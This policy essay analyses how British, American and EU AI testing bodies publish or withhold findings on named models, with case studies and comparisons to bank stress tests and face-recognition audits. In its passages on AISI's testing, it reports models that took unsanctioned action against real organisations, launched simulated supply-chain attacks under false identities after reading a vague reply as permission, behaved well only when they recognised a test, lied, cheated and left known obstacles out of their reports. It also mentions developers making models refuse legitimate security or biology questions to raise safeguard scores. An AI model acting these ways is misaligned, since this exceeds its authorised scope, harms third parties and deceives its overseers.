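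The assessment has no section on censorship, even though the AI Action Plan had asked for that. Meanwhile, CAISI continued to publish results on cyber capability, for which EO 14409 had just ordered a classified testing process. This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from the two documents. The plan's phrase "as appropriate" allows officials to leave censorship out but does not explain why they did.

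The second of the three reports, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is narrower. It appeared a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before the company was due to publish the weights, which gave defenders a little warning. The testers ran Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would probably be harder.

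The main text of this report does not name the American models used for comparison. It gives an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and a count of four closed models that have completed the attack. It also lists GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench as 24 percent, whereas CAISI's own report had 21.4 percent. The testers probably ran the benchmark under somewhat different conditions, so readers should be careful about comparing scores from separate reports.

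### Objections in Congress

Members of both parties have objected to the halt. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser. He supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA) in testing models but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

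Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He complained mainly that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies from public view, and why officials had blocked its assessments. Like Budd, he focused mostly on Chinese models.

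Khanna was also worried about the centre's leadership. The administration had removed one director in April after four days, and the next resigned in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) in November that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others told the AP that closer ties might bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

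### EO 14409 and the secret framework

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. Agencies may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for telling the public.

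The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether its model is covered and give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the company and the government choose together. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and this part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence. Officials may have good security reasons for classifying the cyber tests, but those reasons apply less obviously to the framework, which mostly concerns who does what and when.

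On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and unclassified, but would not describe its contents. The official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, recounts the exchange in its *Complaint* (2026), which opened a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit on 1 September. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of participating companies, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal basis for the arrangement. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

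In its complaint, the group argues that the government was already making decisions about individual models that outsiders could not check. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to Anthropic, which led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. Before the department lifted the controls on 30 June, a limited set of organisations regained access to Mythos 5 as trusted partners, but the government did not disclose their names or how it had chosen them. The complaint is one side's account, but the Congressional Research Service also records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

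The lawsuit has produced very little so far. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out, as the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. That month it also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about the request. But on 30 October it declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

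Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the government's list of withheld records covers 30 records and 60 pages. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for it, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and internal deliberations and other privileged material. The exemption for classified information is hard to reconcile with what the official had told reporters in August. Officials may have classified all or part of the document later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

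This goes further than the secrecy around bank examinations. US supervisors do not disclose a bank's CAMELS rating, but they publish the rules they use to assign it. Under EO 14409 the government is withholding both the rules and the results.

According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the framework applies to models whose developers do not release them openly. If so, the US government now confidentially reviews closed models, which are mostly American, while its public reports cover open-weight models from China. Americans can therefore read their government's assessment of a Chinese model's safeguards more easily than its assessment of the models they are most likely to use.

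### The European Union

The AI Office's powers to evaluate general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the AI Act's obligations on the companies that make them. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

Article 78 of the Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in enforcing the law to keep the information they obtain confidential. In particular, they must protect trade secrets, source code, the conduct of inspections and investigations, and matters of national security. The article probably still allows the office to publish a finding after removing such material. But the Act does not require officials to publish evaluation results, so those who want to avoid a dispute with a developer can keep the results private.

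The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. The list would show which models the Commission considers powerful enough to need extra rules, but not how they performed in any test. The code of practice that accompanies the Act leaves further disclosure largely to developers. Those that sign it agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

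The AI Office appears to have published no evaluation of a named model by early December 2026. It had held its powers for only four months and may not have completed an evaluation yet, so the lack of publications is weak evidence of how open it will be. Its compulsory powers put it in a better position to publish than its British and American counterparts.

The table sets out the record up to early December 2026.

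| Body | Models named | Domains | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024; Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 | Biology, cyber, software development and safeguards in 2024; cyber prominent in 2026 | The identities of the five models in its May 2024 results, many results on individual models, and sensitive test material |
| CAISI before the June 2026 halt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, four DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking; other American models as comparisons | General capability, cyber, security, censorship, cost and adoption | Probably most of its more than 40 completed evaluations, and the contents of its private tests |
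| CAISI since the halt | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3; Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 among the comparisons for GLM-5.2 | For GLM-5.2, general capability, cyber, agent security and safeguards; for Kimi K3, cyber | Separate reports on American models, and censorship findings for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |
| Agencies acting under EO 14409 | None | Cyber | Benchmarks, thresholds, results, the framework's text and the names of trusted partners |
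| EU AI Office | None found | None found | Any evaluation results it may hold |

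## How a published finding puts pressure on a developer

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Anyone who claims that publication makes AI developers accountable therefore has to specify who the forum is, what developers answer for, and what happens if their answers are poor.

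In 2009, banks answered to their supervisors for their capital, and a bank that was short had six months to raise more. AISI, by contrast, only advises developers, so other people have to impose any consequences of its findings. They can only do so if they know what AISI found.

### The steps from a report to a changed model

The argument for naming models has five steps, each of which someone could reasonably doubt:

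1. Readers can trace the finding to one developer.
2. Some of those readers have power over the developer, as customers, insurers, investors, legislators and courts do.
3. They can compare the finding with results for rival models.
4. They act on it, or the developer expects them to.
5. The developer changes the model, and not only the way it presents the model.

Naming the model makes a finding traceable, but it may also lead readers to blame the developer for something the testers caused. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributed 19 such actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its own account, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had given the agents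 live internet access, switched off the filters that block cyberattacks, and not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

Testers can deal with much of this by publishing the test conditions along with the result. AISI had itself listed the unclear instructions as a possible cause. Comparing the models also helps. OpenAI says its model took only two of the actions, so Anthropic's apparently took the rest. If both models worked under the same conditions, the set-up alone doesn't explain that difference, although one model may have had more runs.

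It is harder to establish whether anyone with power reads these reports. The readers who matter are mostly professionals, such as a hospital's procurement staff, an insurer pricing cyber cover or a legislator's aide. AISI's technical reports run to dozens of pages, and few people who use a chatbot at work will open one, but journalists pass the main result on to these professionals within a day or so. Courts may also read a report years later, and a developer that was publicly warned about its model will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. There is little evidence that buyers use the reports, though. Senator Budd said the American reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

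Comparison is probably the weakest step currently. Investors in 2009 could compare 19 banks, but an AI buyer who reads that a model misbehaved in some fraction of test runs usually has no equivalent figure for the competing product, and scores from separate reports may rest on different conditions. The joint British and American reports of 2024, which listed rivals' scores, show that testers can provide the comparison when they want to. Even comparing a model with the same company's previous one is useful, because it shows whether the company is getting better or worse, and a developer can't easily dismiss a decline as a limitation of the technology.

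A finding that a model is exceptionally good at cyberattacks will also make some customers want it more, because it implies that the model is exceptionally good with software. Pressure towards safety therefore comes mainly from findings about weak safeguards or bad conduct. A company that runs an AI agent on its own systems has reason to avoid one that ignores the limits of its task. Moving to another supplier may be expensive, but a developer might fix the problem just because it expects some customers to leave, so a finding can create pressure even if no customers visibly switch.

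Finally, a developer can improve its score without improving its model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, warned that developers may train a model on the material later used to test it, which the institute likened to seeing an exam paper in advance. Testers can guard against this by keeping their questions private and replacing them often, but that doesn't help when a model recognises that it is being tested, as models increasingly do. A model that behaves well only under test would produce the same improvement in scores expected if the accountability argument were right. Reports of what models do in real use offer some protection, since they don't depend on a staged test.

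### What naming did in other fields

The study people most often cite for the effect of naming AI companies is an old one, *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in early 2018. It audited three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, named the companies (IBM, Microsoft and Face++), and showed that all three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test about seven months later and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The table gives error rates in percent.

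| Company | Named in first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up | Everyone, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's rate in the follow-up was close to the original rates of IBM and Face++. Because the products themselves changed, this is better evidence than a company's promise to improve.

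Raji and Buolamwini's study is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. They had no earlier measurement for Amazon or Kairos, so nobody knows whether those two also improved over the same months. The named companies differed from these two in other ways, and five companies are too few to average out such differences. IBM's 17 percent error rate is also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. The named companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors had used, and had the most room to improve on the group where their errors were worst. Being named probably sped up the fixes, since three companies greatly reduced the same neglected weakness within months, but the study can't show how large that effect was.

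The auditors also didn't need anyone's consent. They sent photographs to services that anyone could pay to use, so the companies couldn't punish them by withdrawing access. When the follow-up named Amazon, the company publicly disputed the method, but the results stayed public.

The US government has published named results on face recognition for much longer. NIST ran its first Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000, and from 2017 it accepted submissions continuously. Taking part is voluntary and free, though NIST limits how often a developer may submit. The developer sends a working version of its software, and NIST runs it on large collections of images that the developer never sees, then publishes the results under the developer's name. In 2023 NIST split the programme in two, with one part for recognising people and the other for other kinds of face analysis, such as estimating age. It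 was still publishing new results in 2025.

Accuracy improved greatly over that time. In a 2018 report, NIST found that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014. But NIST attributed the gain to deep neural networks, which developers would surely have adopted without published rankings. The rankings did give developers a reason to care about their position, because they advertise it and government buyers consult the rankings.

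NIST has also published findings that were uncomfortable for developers. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, in NIST's *Demographic Effects* (2019), tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers and found that many wrongly matched two different people far more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. The rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. Error rates also varied greatly between developers, and the fairest algorithms were among the most accurate, so a buyer could choose a better one by name. Amazon, which was then selling face recognition to police forces, had not submitted its software and maintained that NIST's test didn't suit its cloud service. Almost a hundred developers risked a bad public result for the chance of a good one, but because the test was voluntary, it missed one of the products the public was most worried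 about. There is also no guarantee that the software a vendor sends to NIST is the version it sells.

Other industries offer larger samples, but their results are less encouraging. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in a study published in 2003, credited the grades with cutting hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. This became one of the best-known successes of public disclosure, but Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the case in 2019 with better data and found no health benefit. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades came in, and illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had changed nothing, so the decline probably reflected the end of the outbreak. New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital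 around 1990, and Pennsylvania followed. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, found that surgeons and hospitals in both states responded partly by avoiding the sickest patients, who then fared worse. An AI developer might similarly make a model refuse legitimate security or biology questions, which would improve its safeguard score but hinder researchers.

### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations

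OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026. On 28 September AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, and wanted to know whether it would attack targets outside that exercise, as models had done in the summer's incidents. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did affected a real system. AISI also switched off the filters that would normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

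Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never completed one, but it was given a smaller set of tests. In a typical run, Astra created false identities and used them to submit malicious code to an outside software project. It often asked for permission first, and when an automated reply told it to use its judgement, it sometimes took that as a yes.

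Constantin reports that in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 once AISI told Astra plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Business customers can use this finding more readily than any other in the report. AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

OpenAI had at least some of AISI's results well before the public saw the full report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a section on the institute's alignment testing, which checks whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. Six days later OpenAI revised the card to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The revision changed the presentation, but it was useful because it made the company's claims more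 accurate.

OpenAI had written in its safety overview that its evaluations, taken together, showed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. AISI's headline finding was that Astra was more than four times as likely to carry out an attack. Both may be right, since OpenAI was summarising many kinds of test and AISI examined one kind of situation with the filters off. A customer who had only OpenAI's summary would have missed an important exception to it.

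Within a day of AISI's report, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the decision to problems in internal testing. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting honestly what it had done.

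AISI had found that Astra failed to stay within scope, but its published report is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's cancellation. The cancellation came only a few hours after the report, which is probably too little time for a company to test, debate and cancel a major product, and the reasons OpenAI gave came from its own evaluations. AISI's private feedback may have prompted OpenAI to look harder at the problem, or both organisations may have been reacting to the summer's incidents, which would have made any tester look for this behaviour.

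The evidence from later models is mixed, with little sign so far that OpenAI's models became clearly better behaved in the two months after AISI's report. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the new system card, relays OpenAI's summary that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. The card again covers findings by AISI, which Mowshowitz lists under the heading "Misaligned!". OpenAI's launch announcement, however, reported fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, measured whether the models could break into a well-defended simulated network, which is a test of their capabilities rather than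 of how they choose to behave.

The case also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of publication from the effect of testing, because a developer that learns privately about a flaw already has reasons to fix it. Showing that publication makes a difference would require comparing flaws that AISI reported only in private with flaws it also made public, and only AISI and the developers have the information to do that.

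### What developers can do to a tester they dislike

AISI could run the Astra test before release, with the filters off, only because OpenAI allowed it. A developer deciding whether to allow such tests weighs what it gains, such as free expert testing and some credibility with customers, against the chance of a damaging report. A damaging report harms the developer more when findings are published by name, so at some point the developer may refuse access, offer it too late to be useful, or ask for gentler wording as a condition of continuing.

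Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described AI companies' cooperation with British and American testers as partly an attempt to avoid strict rules. If that is right, developers' willingness to be tested depends on how likely they think legislation is, and a government that rules out regulation also weakens its own testers. ABC News reported that in September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

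In the cases that are public, developers have not responded to embarrassing findings by refusing further tests. AISI's August incident report embarrassed both Anthropic and OpenAI, but OpenAI's system card still included AISI's results on Astra a month later. After the September report on Astra's conduct, AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which OpenAI presumably had to arrange. OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. So at least one leading developer seems to value government testing enough to accept some bad publicity.

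These cases are a biased sample, because the public doesn't find out if a developer turns AISI away, or if AISI softens a sentence to stay on good terms with one. By late October 2026, the only closed models to which AISI had devoted a named report were made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Its publications list to that date shows research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but no report devoted to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. A casual reader of the headlines could conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI make the most troublesome models, but they may just have let AISI examine their models most closely.

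Economic theory suggests that selective publication might correct itself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that silence can become as informative as a bad result. Suppose five developers know that they would score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for safety, and buyers see only the scores that developers choose to publish. If all are silent, buyers assume an average of 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Buyers then assume that the silent ones average 2, so the developer with 3 gains by publishing, and then so does the one with 2. Only the developer with 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score.

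The reasoning works only if buyers know that a developer has a result and could publish it. With AI models they usually don't, because a report can be missing for reasons other than refusal. A public list of the models AISI had asked to test, with the developers' answers, would restore some of the pressure on developers who refuse and take some of it off those who cooperate. The list would have to distinguish refusals from cases where AISI lacked the time or interest to test a model, or it would be unfair to developers who hadn't refused.

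Since 2025, CAISI has published reports mainly on foreign models. These reports may well be accurate and useful to American buyers, but publishing them creates accountability only if the developer has to answer to the people reading, and a Chinese company answers to few people in Washington. American developers, meanwhile, face little pressure from the reports and can use them to sell against foreign competitors. Readers abroad may reasonably suspect that CAISI chose which models to evaluate for political reasons, and discount the findings even where the measurements are sound.

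### Who reads the draft first

How far developers can negotiate the wording of a finding depends on their agreements with testers. Little is public about what those agreements allow, and even less since CAISI took down documents about its own. When NIST announced the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it promised the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not say in the announcement whether a company may read a report before publication, ask for changes or block it.

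METR, the private research group behind the phishing demonstration described earlier, has been more open about such terms. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement, and said in its published report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR said this condition applied to none of its other published reports. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in checking the text because it had shared sensitive internal information for the evaluation. Readers can't tell what METR would have written without the condition, but because METR disclosed it, they can take it into account.

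"Prior review" can mean at least three things. A developer may check a draft for factual mistakes, which takes little effort and improves the report. It may ask the tester to remove trade secrets or details that would help attackers, which is reasonable if someone other than the developer decides what qualifies. Or it may approve the whole text, which makes the report partly the developer's. A government tester could accept the first two, refuse the third, and state the terms of the review in every report.

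Developers also have influence through security requirements. When OpenAI set out its plans for testing Astra, it said it would work with relevant government agencies and selected safety organisations, and would recommend security controls to outside testers running higher-risk evaluations. That was sensible after a summer in which test agents had reached real systems. But it also means that OpenAI helps choose who tests its model and under what precautions, and a tester who objected to a condition would find it hard to prove that it served any purpose other than safety.

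### A right of reply and a duty to be tested

A right of reply lets the developer respond to a finding but not block its publication. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has long worked this way. It sends an agency the draft, usually allows between 7 and 30 days for comments, and prints the agency's response with the report. The auditors can correct their mistakes, and if they stand by a disputed finding, readers see both sides. OpenAI's account of the August incident partly served as a reply, since it gave the company's view of the test conditions. But it appeared on OpenAI's own website, where someone reading AISI's report might never find it.

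The main drawback of giving a developer time to comment before publication is delay. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and a 30-day comment period would have taken up more than a third of that time. A week is probably enough for a developer that took part in the tests and has already seen the results, though anything that might expose a vulnerability should get longer. If the developer doesn't answer in time, the tester can publish and add the reply later.

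A right of reply makes naming fairer, but developers can still refuse to cooperate. Governments have two ways around that, and the simpler one is to test products anyone can buy. ABC News, contrasting car safety with AI testing, notes that the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The agency can buy those cars from ordinary dealers. AI testers could do the same with a paid account, much as the face-analysis auditors did in 2018. They would learn how a public model behaves with its safeguards on, which is what most customers need to know. But they couldn't test it before release or with its filters off, so the Astra test would have been impossible. A developer could also close the account, unless the law prevented it.

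The other way is to make testing compulsory, as it was for the 19 banks in SCAP. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued for something close to this in 2024. Experts it interviewed said that evaluations did not always change what companies did or whether they released a model, and the institute concluded that only regulation would give companies a reason to take the results seriously. It recommended giving regulators new powers to examine models and the option to block releases that appear unsafe. A tester with such powers could publish an unwelcome finding without losing access to the developer's next model, and every leading developer would be equally exposed to such findings. The EU's AI Office already has some of these powers.

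A law can force a developer to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the developer's engineers helpful. Testers often need those engineers to explain how the filters work or why a score looks odd, and a company that expects a hostile report may send its lawyers instead. Bank supervisors have the same worry, so they publish some results but keep their conversations with bankers private. An AI tester with compulsory access could likewise publish its measurements and keep what the engineers told it private.

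## What makes a published result believable

A finding can put pressure on a developer only if readers believe it. Very few readers can repeat the test, so they have to judge the evaluator instead. Credibility here means a reader's warranted confidence that the evaluator would have reported a bad result if there had been one. An evaluator that everyone trusts but that quietly drops its bad results is not credible in this sense.

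Even when a test is accurate, how much a clean report tells readers depends on whether the evaluator reports the flaws it finds. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw and that the evaluator's test always detects it. If the evaluator reports every flaw, a clean report means the model is sound. If it clears half of the flawed models anyway, 90 models get clean reports and 10 of those, or about 11 percent, have the flaw. If it clears them all, a clean report leaves readers with the same 20 percent risk they started with.

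Readers can't observe whether an evaluator would have published bad news, so they have to infer it. They can start with its independence, since an evaluator that loses money, staff or access when it publishes bad news has a reason to keep quiet. AISI looks weak by this standard. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but that access evidently depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the companies.

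An evaluator's record of publishing unwelcome findings is usually better evidence of its credibility than its legal position is. AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks four days after Politico's story. It may have set the date before the story appeared, but it didn't postpone an embarrassing report on an American model while its access was in doubt. CAISI has reported mainly on Chinese models, so its unwelcome findings would be ones that make those models look good.

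Even a brave evaluator can choose tests that favour the answer it expects, so readers also need to see its method. It can also run ten evaluations and release only the three it likes, unless it has committed in advance to a rule about what it will publish. A statute requires the Fed to publish a summary of its stress-test results every year, whether or not they are flattering, while AISI and CAISI decide case by case what to publish.

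### Why silence about a model says so little

In Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument, developers with good scores publish them and buyers learn to treat silence as bad news, which would make a publication rule almost unnecessary. But the argument assumes that buyers know every developer has a score. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure is only partial when they don't.

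Suppose there are ten developers, two at each safety score from 1 to 5, and a government has tested one of each pair. Buyers don't know which ones were tested. The tested developers with scores of 3, 4 and 5 publish their results. That leaves seven silent developers: the five untested ones, who average 3, and the two tested ones with scores of 1 and 2. Together they average 18 divided by 7, or about 2.6. The two low scorers do better by staying silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from the untested developers. AI buyers are in this position now, since they can't tell whether AISI has tested a model that has no report.

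A legal ban on disclosure stops the process completely. If no developer may reveal its score, buyers can only assume the average of 3. Banks are under such a ban with their CAMELS ratings. Sound banks had every reason to tell insurers their ratings, and insurers would soon have drawn conclusions about the banks that refused, but the FDIC prevented this by issuing a reminder of the ban.

The fear of runs is a fairly good reason to keep banks' results secret. That reason doesn't carry over to AI, since a customer who leaves an AI developer doesn't endanger other customers' savings. The classified assessments under EO 14409 need a security justification instead. As with banks, a developer with a reassuring classified result can't show it to customers, so it looks no better to them than a developer with an alarming one.

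### Opening the evaluator's methods to criticism

Publication also makes the evaluator accountable for its work. Tarullo thought opening supervisors' methods to discussion would be useful even if the supervisors kept each bank's results private.

Until 2018, the Fed gave only a broad description of its stress-test models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it released more about certain equations and key variables, and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still withheld the full models. Banks wanted more disclosure because their capital requirements depended on the results, and their trade groups sued the Fed over the secrecy in December 2024.

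Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had earlier led its bank supervision, opposed the Fed's October 2025 proposals to publish the model documentation. He warned that banks could game models they had seen in full, and that the test would respond more slowly to new risks. The board adopted the reforms anyway in September 2026.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) formally analyzes the worry about gaming. Keeping the Fed's stress-test model secret deters gaming but can also deter good lending. If the model predicts a 3 percent loss on some kind of property loan that would really lose 8 percent in a recession, a bank that knows this can make many of those loans and still pass. But a bank that can't see the model may refuse to make a sound loan for fear that the model will wrongly treat it as risky and the bank will fail the test.

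A regulator can fix the second problem by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may still be best, for instance when banks have a large appetite for risk or capital shortfalls aren't very costly. In the 2017 version of their paper, they also found that secrecy isn't the best policy when the regulator is uncertain enough about the banks' characteristics.

Their model supports neither full secrecy nor full openness, and the right amount of disclosure depends on facts that are hard to measure. For AI, the danger of gaming comes mostly from releasing the test items, which a developer can train on. Publishing the scoring rules, the number of attempts and the computing budget helps developers game the test much less, and critics need those details most.

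### CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro concluded that the model lagged the American frontier by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months (CAISI, 2026). It is hard for readers to know how far to trust CAISI's estimate, because the agency's political leaders had reason to like it. When the first DeepSeek report came out in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick praising it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

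CAISI used item response theory, as it later did for GLM-5.2. For a model with ability θ and a task with difficulty δ, the method assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted this to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. This means that V4 Pro would succeed about one time in four on a task where Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time.

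The table gives the results behind the estimate, in percent.

| Benchmark | Access to the tasks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | CAISI keeps them private | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74 | 72 | 79 |
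| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the six benchmarks in the lower part of the table, and nearly all of its deficit comes from the top three. Sceptical readers complained that an American agency had found American models strongest on tests that nobody else could run.

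That complaint fits only PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation, an outside body, built the ARC tasks, and CAISI described CTF-Archive as public in its July report on GLM-5.2. The pattern also has an innocent explanation. A model's training data may have included public questions or close variants of them, in which case the model would do worse on new ones. CAISI can't settle the matter for PortBench by releasing the tasks, because that would spoil them as a test.

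The weighting is probably a bigger weakness than the secrecy. CAISI gave its five domains equal weight and divided each domain's share equally among its benchmarks. In the table, CTF-Archive makes up all of cyber, ARC-AGI-2 all of abstract reasoning and PortBench half of software, so those three tests carry half the total weight, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth. Someone who cared more about science and mathematics could defend a different weighting and get a shorter lag. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's CTF-Archive score from a subset of the tasks, so a score that carries a fifth of the total weight is less certain than it looks.

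The statistical method is also open to doubt. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that the standard methods were designed for. An exam board usually has data from thousands of students, whereas CAISI had data from 35 models.

CAISI's report already addresses some of these concerns. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it had the results, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests to suit its conclusion. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly, disclosed the computing budgets, and promised fuller descriptions of PortBench and the statistical method. But it had not committed to publishing the report whatever the outcome, so readers don't know whether it would have released a finding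 that DeepSeek had caught up.

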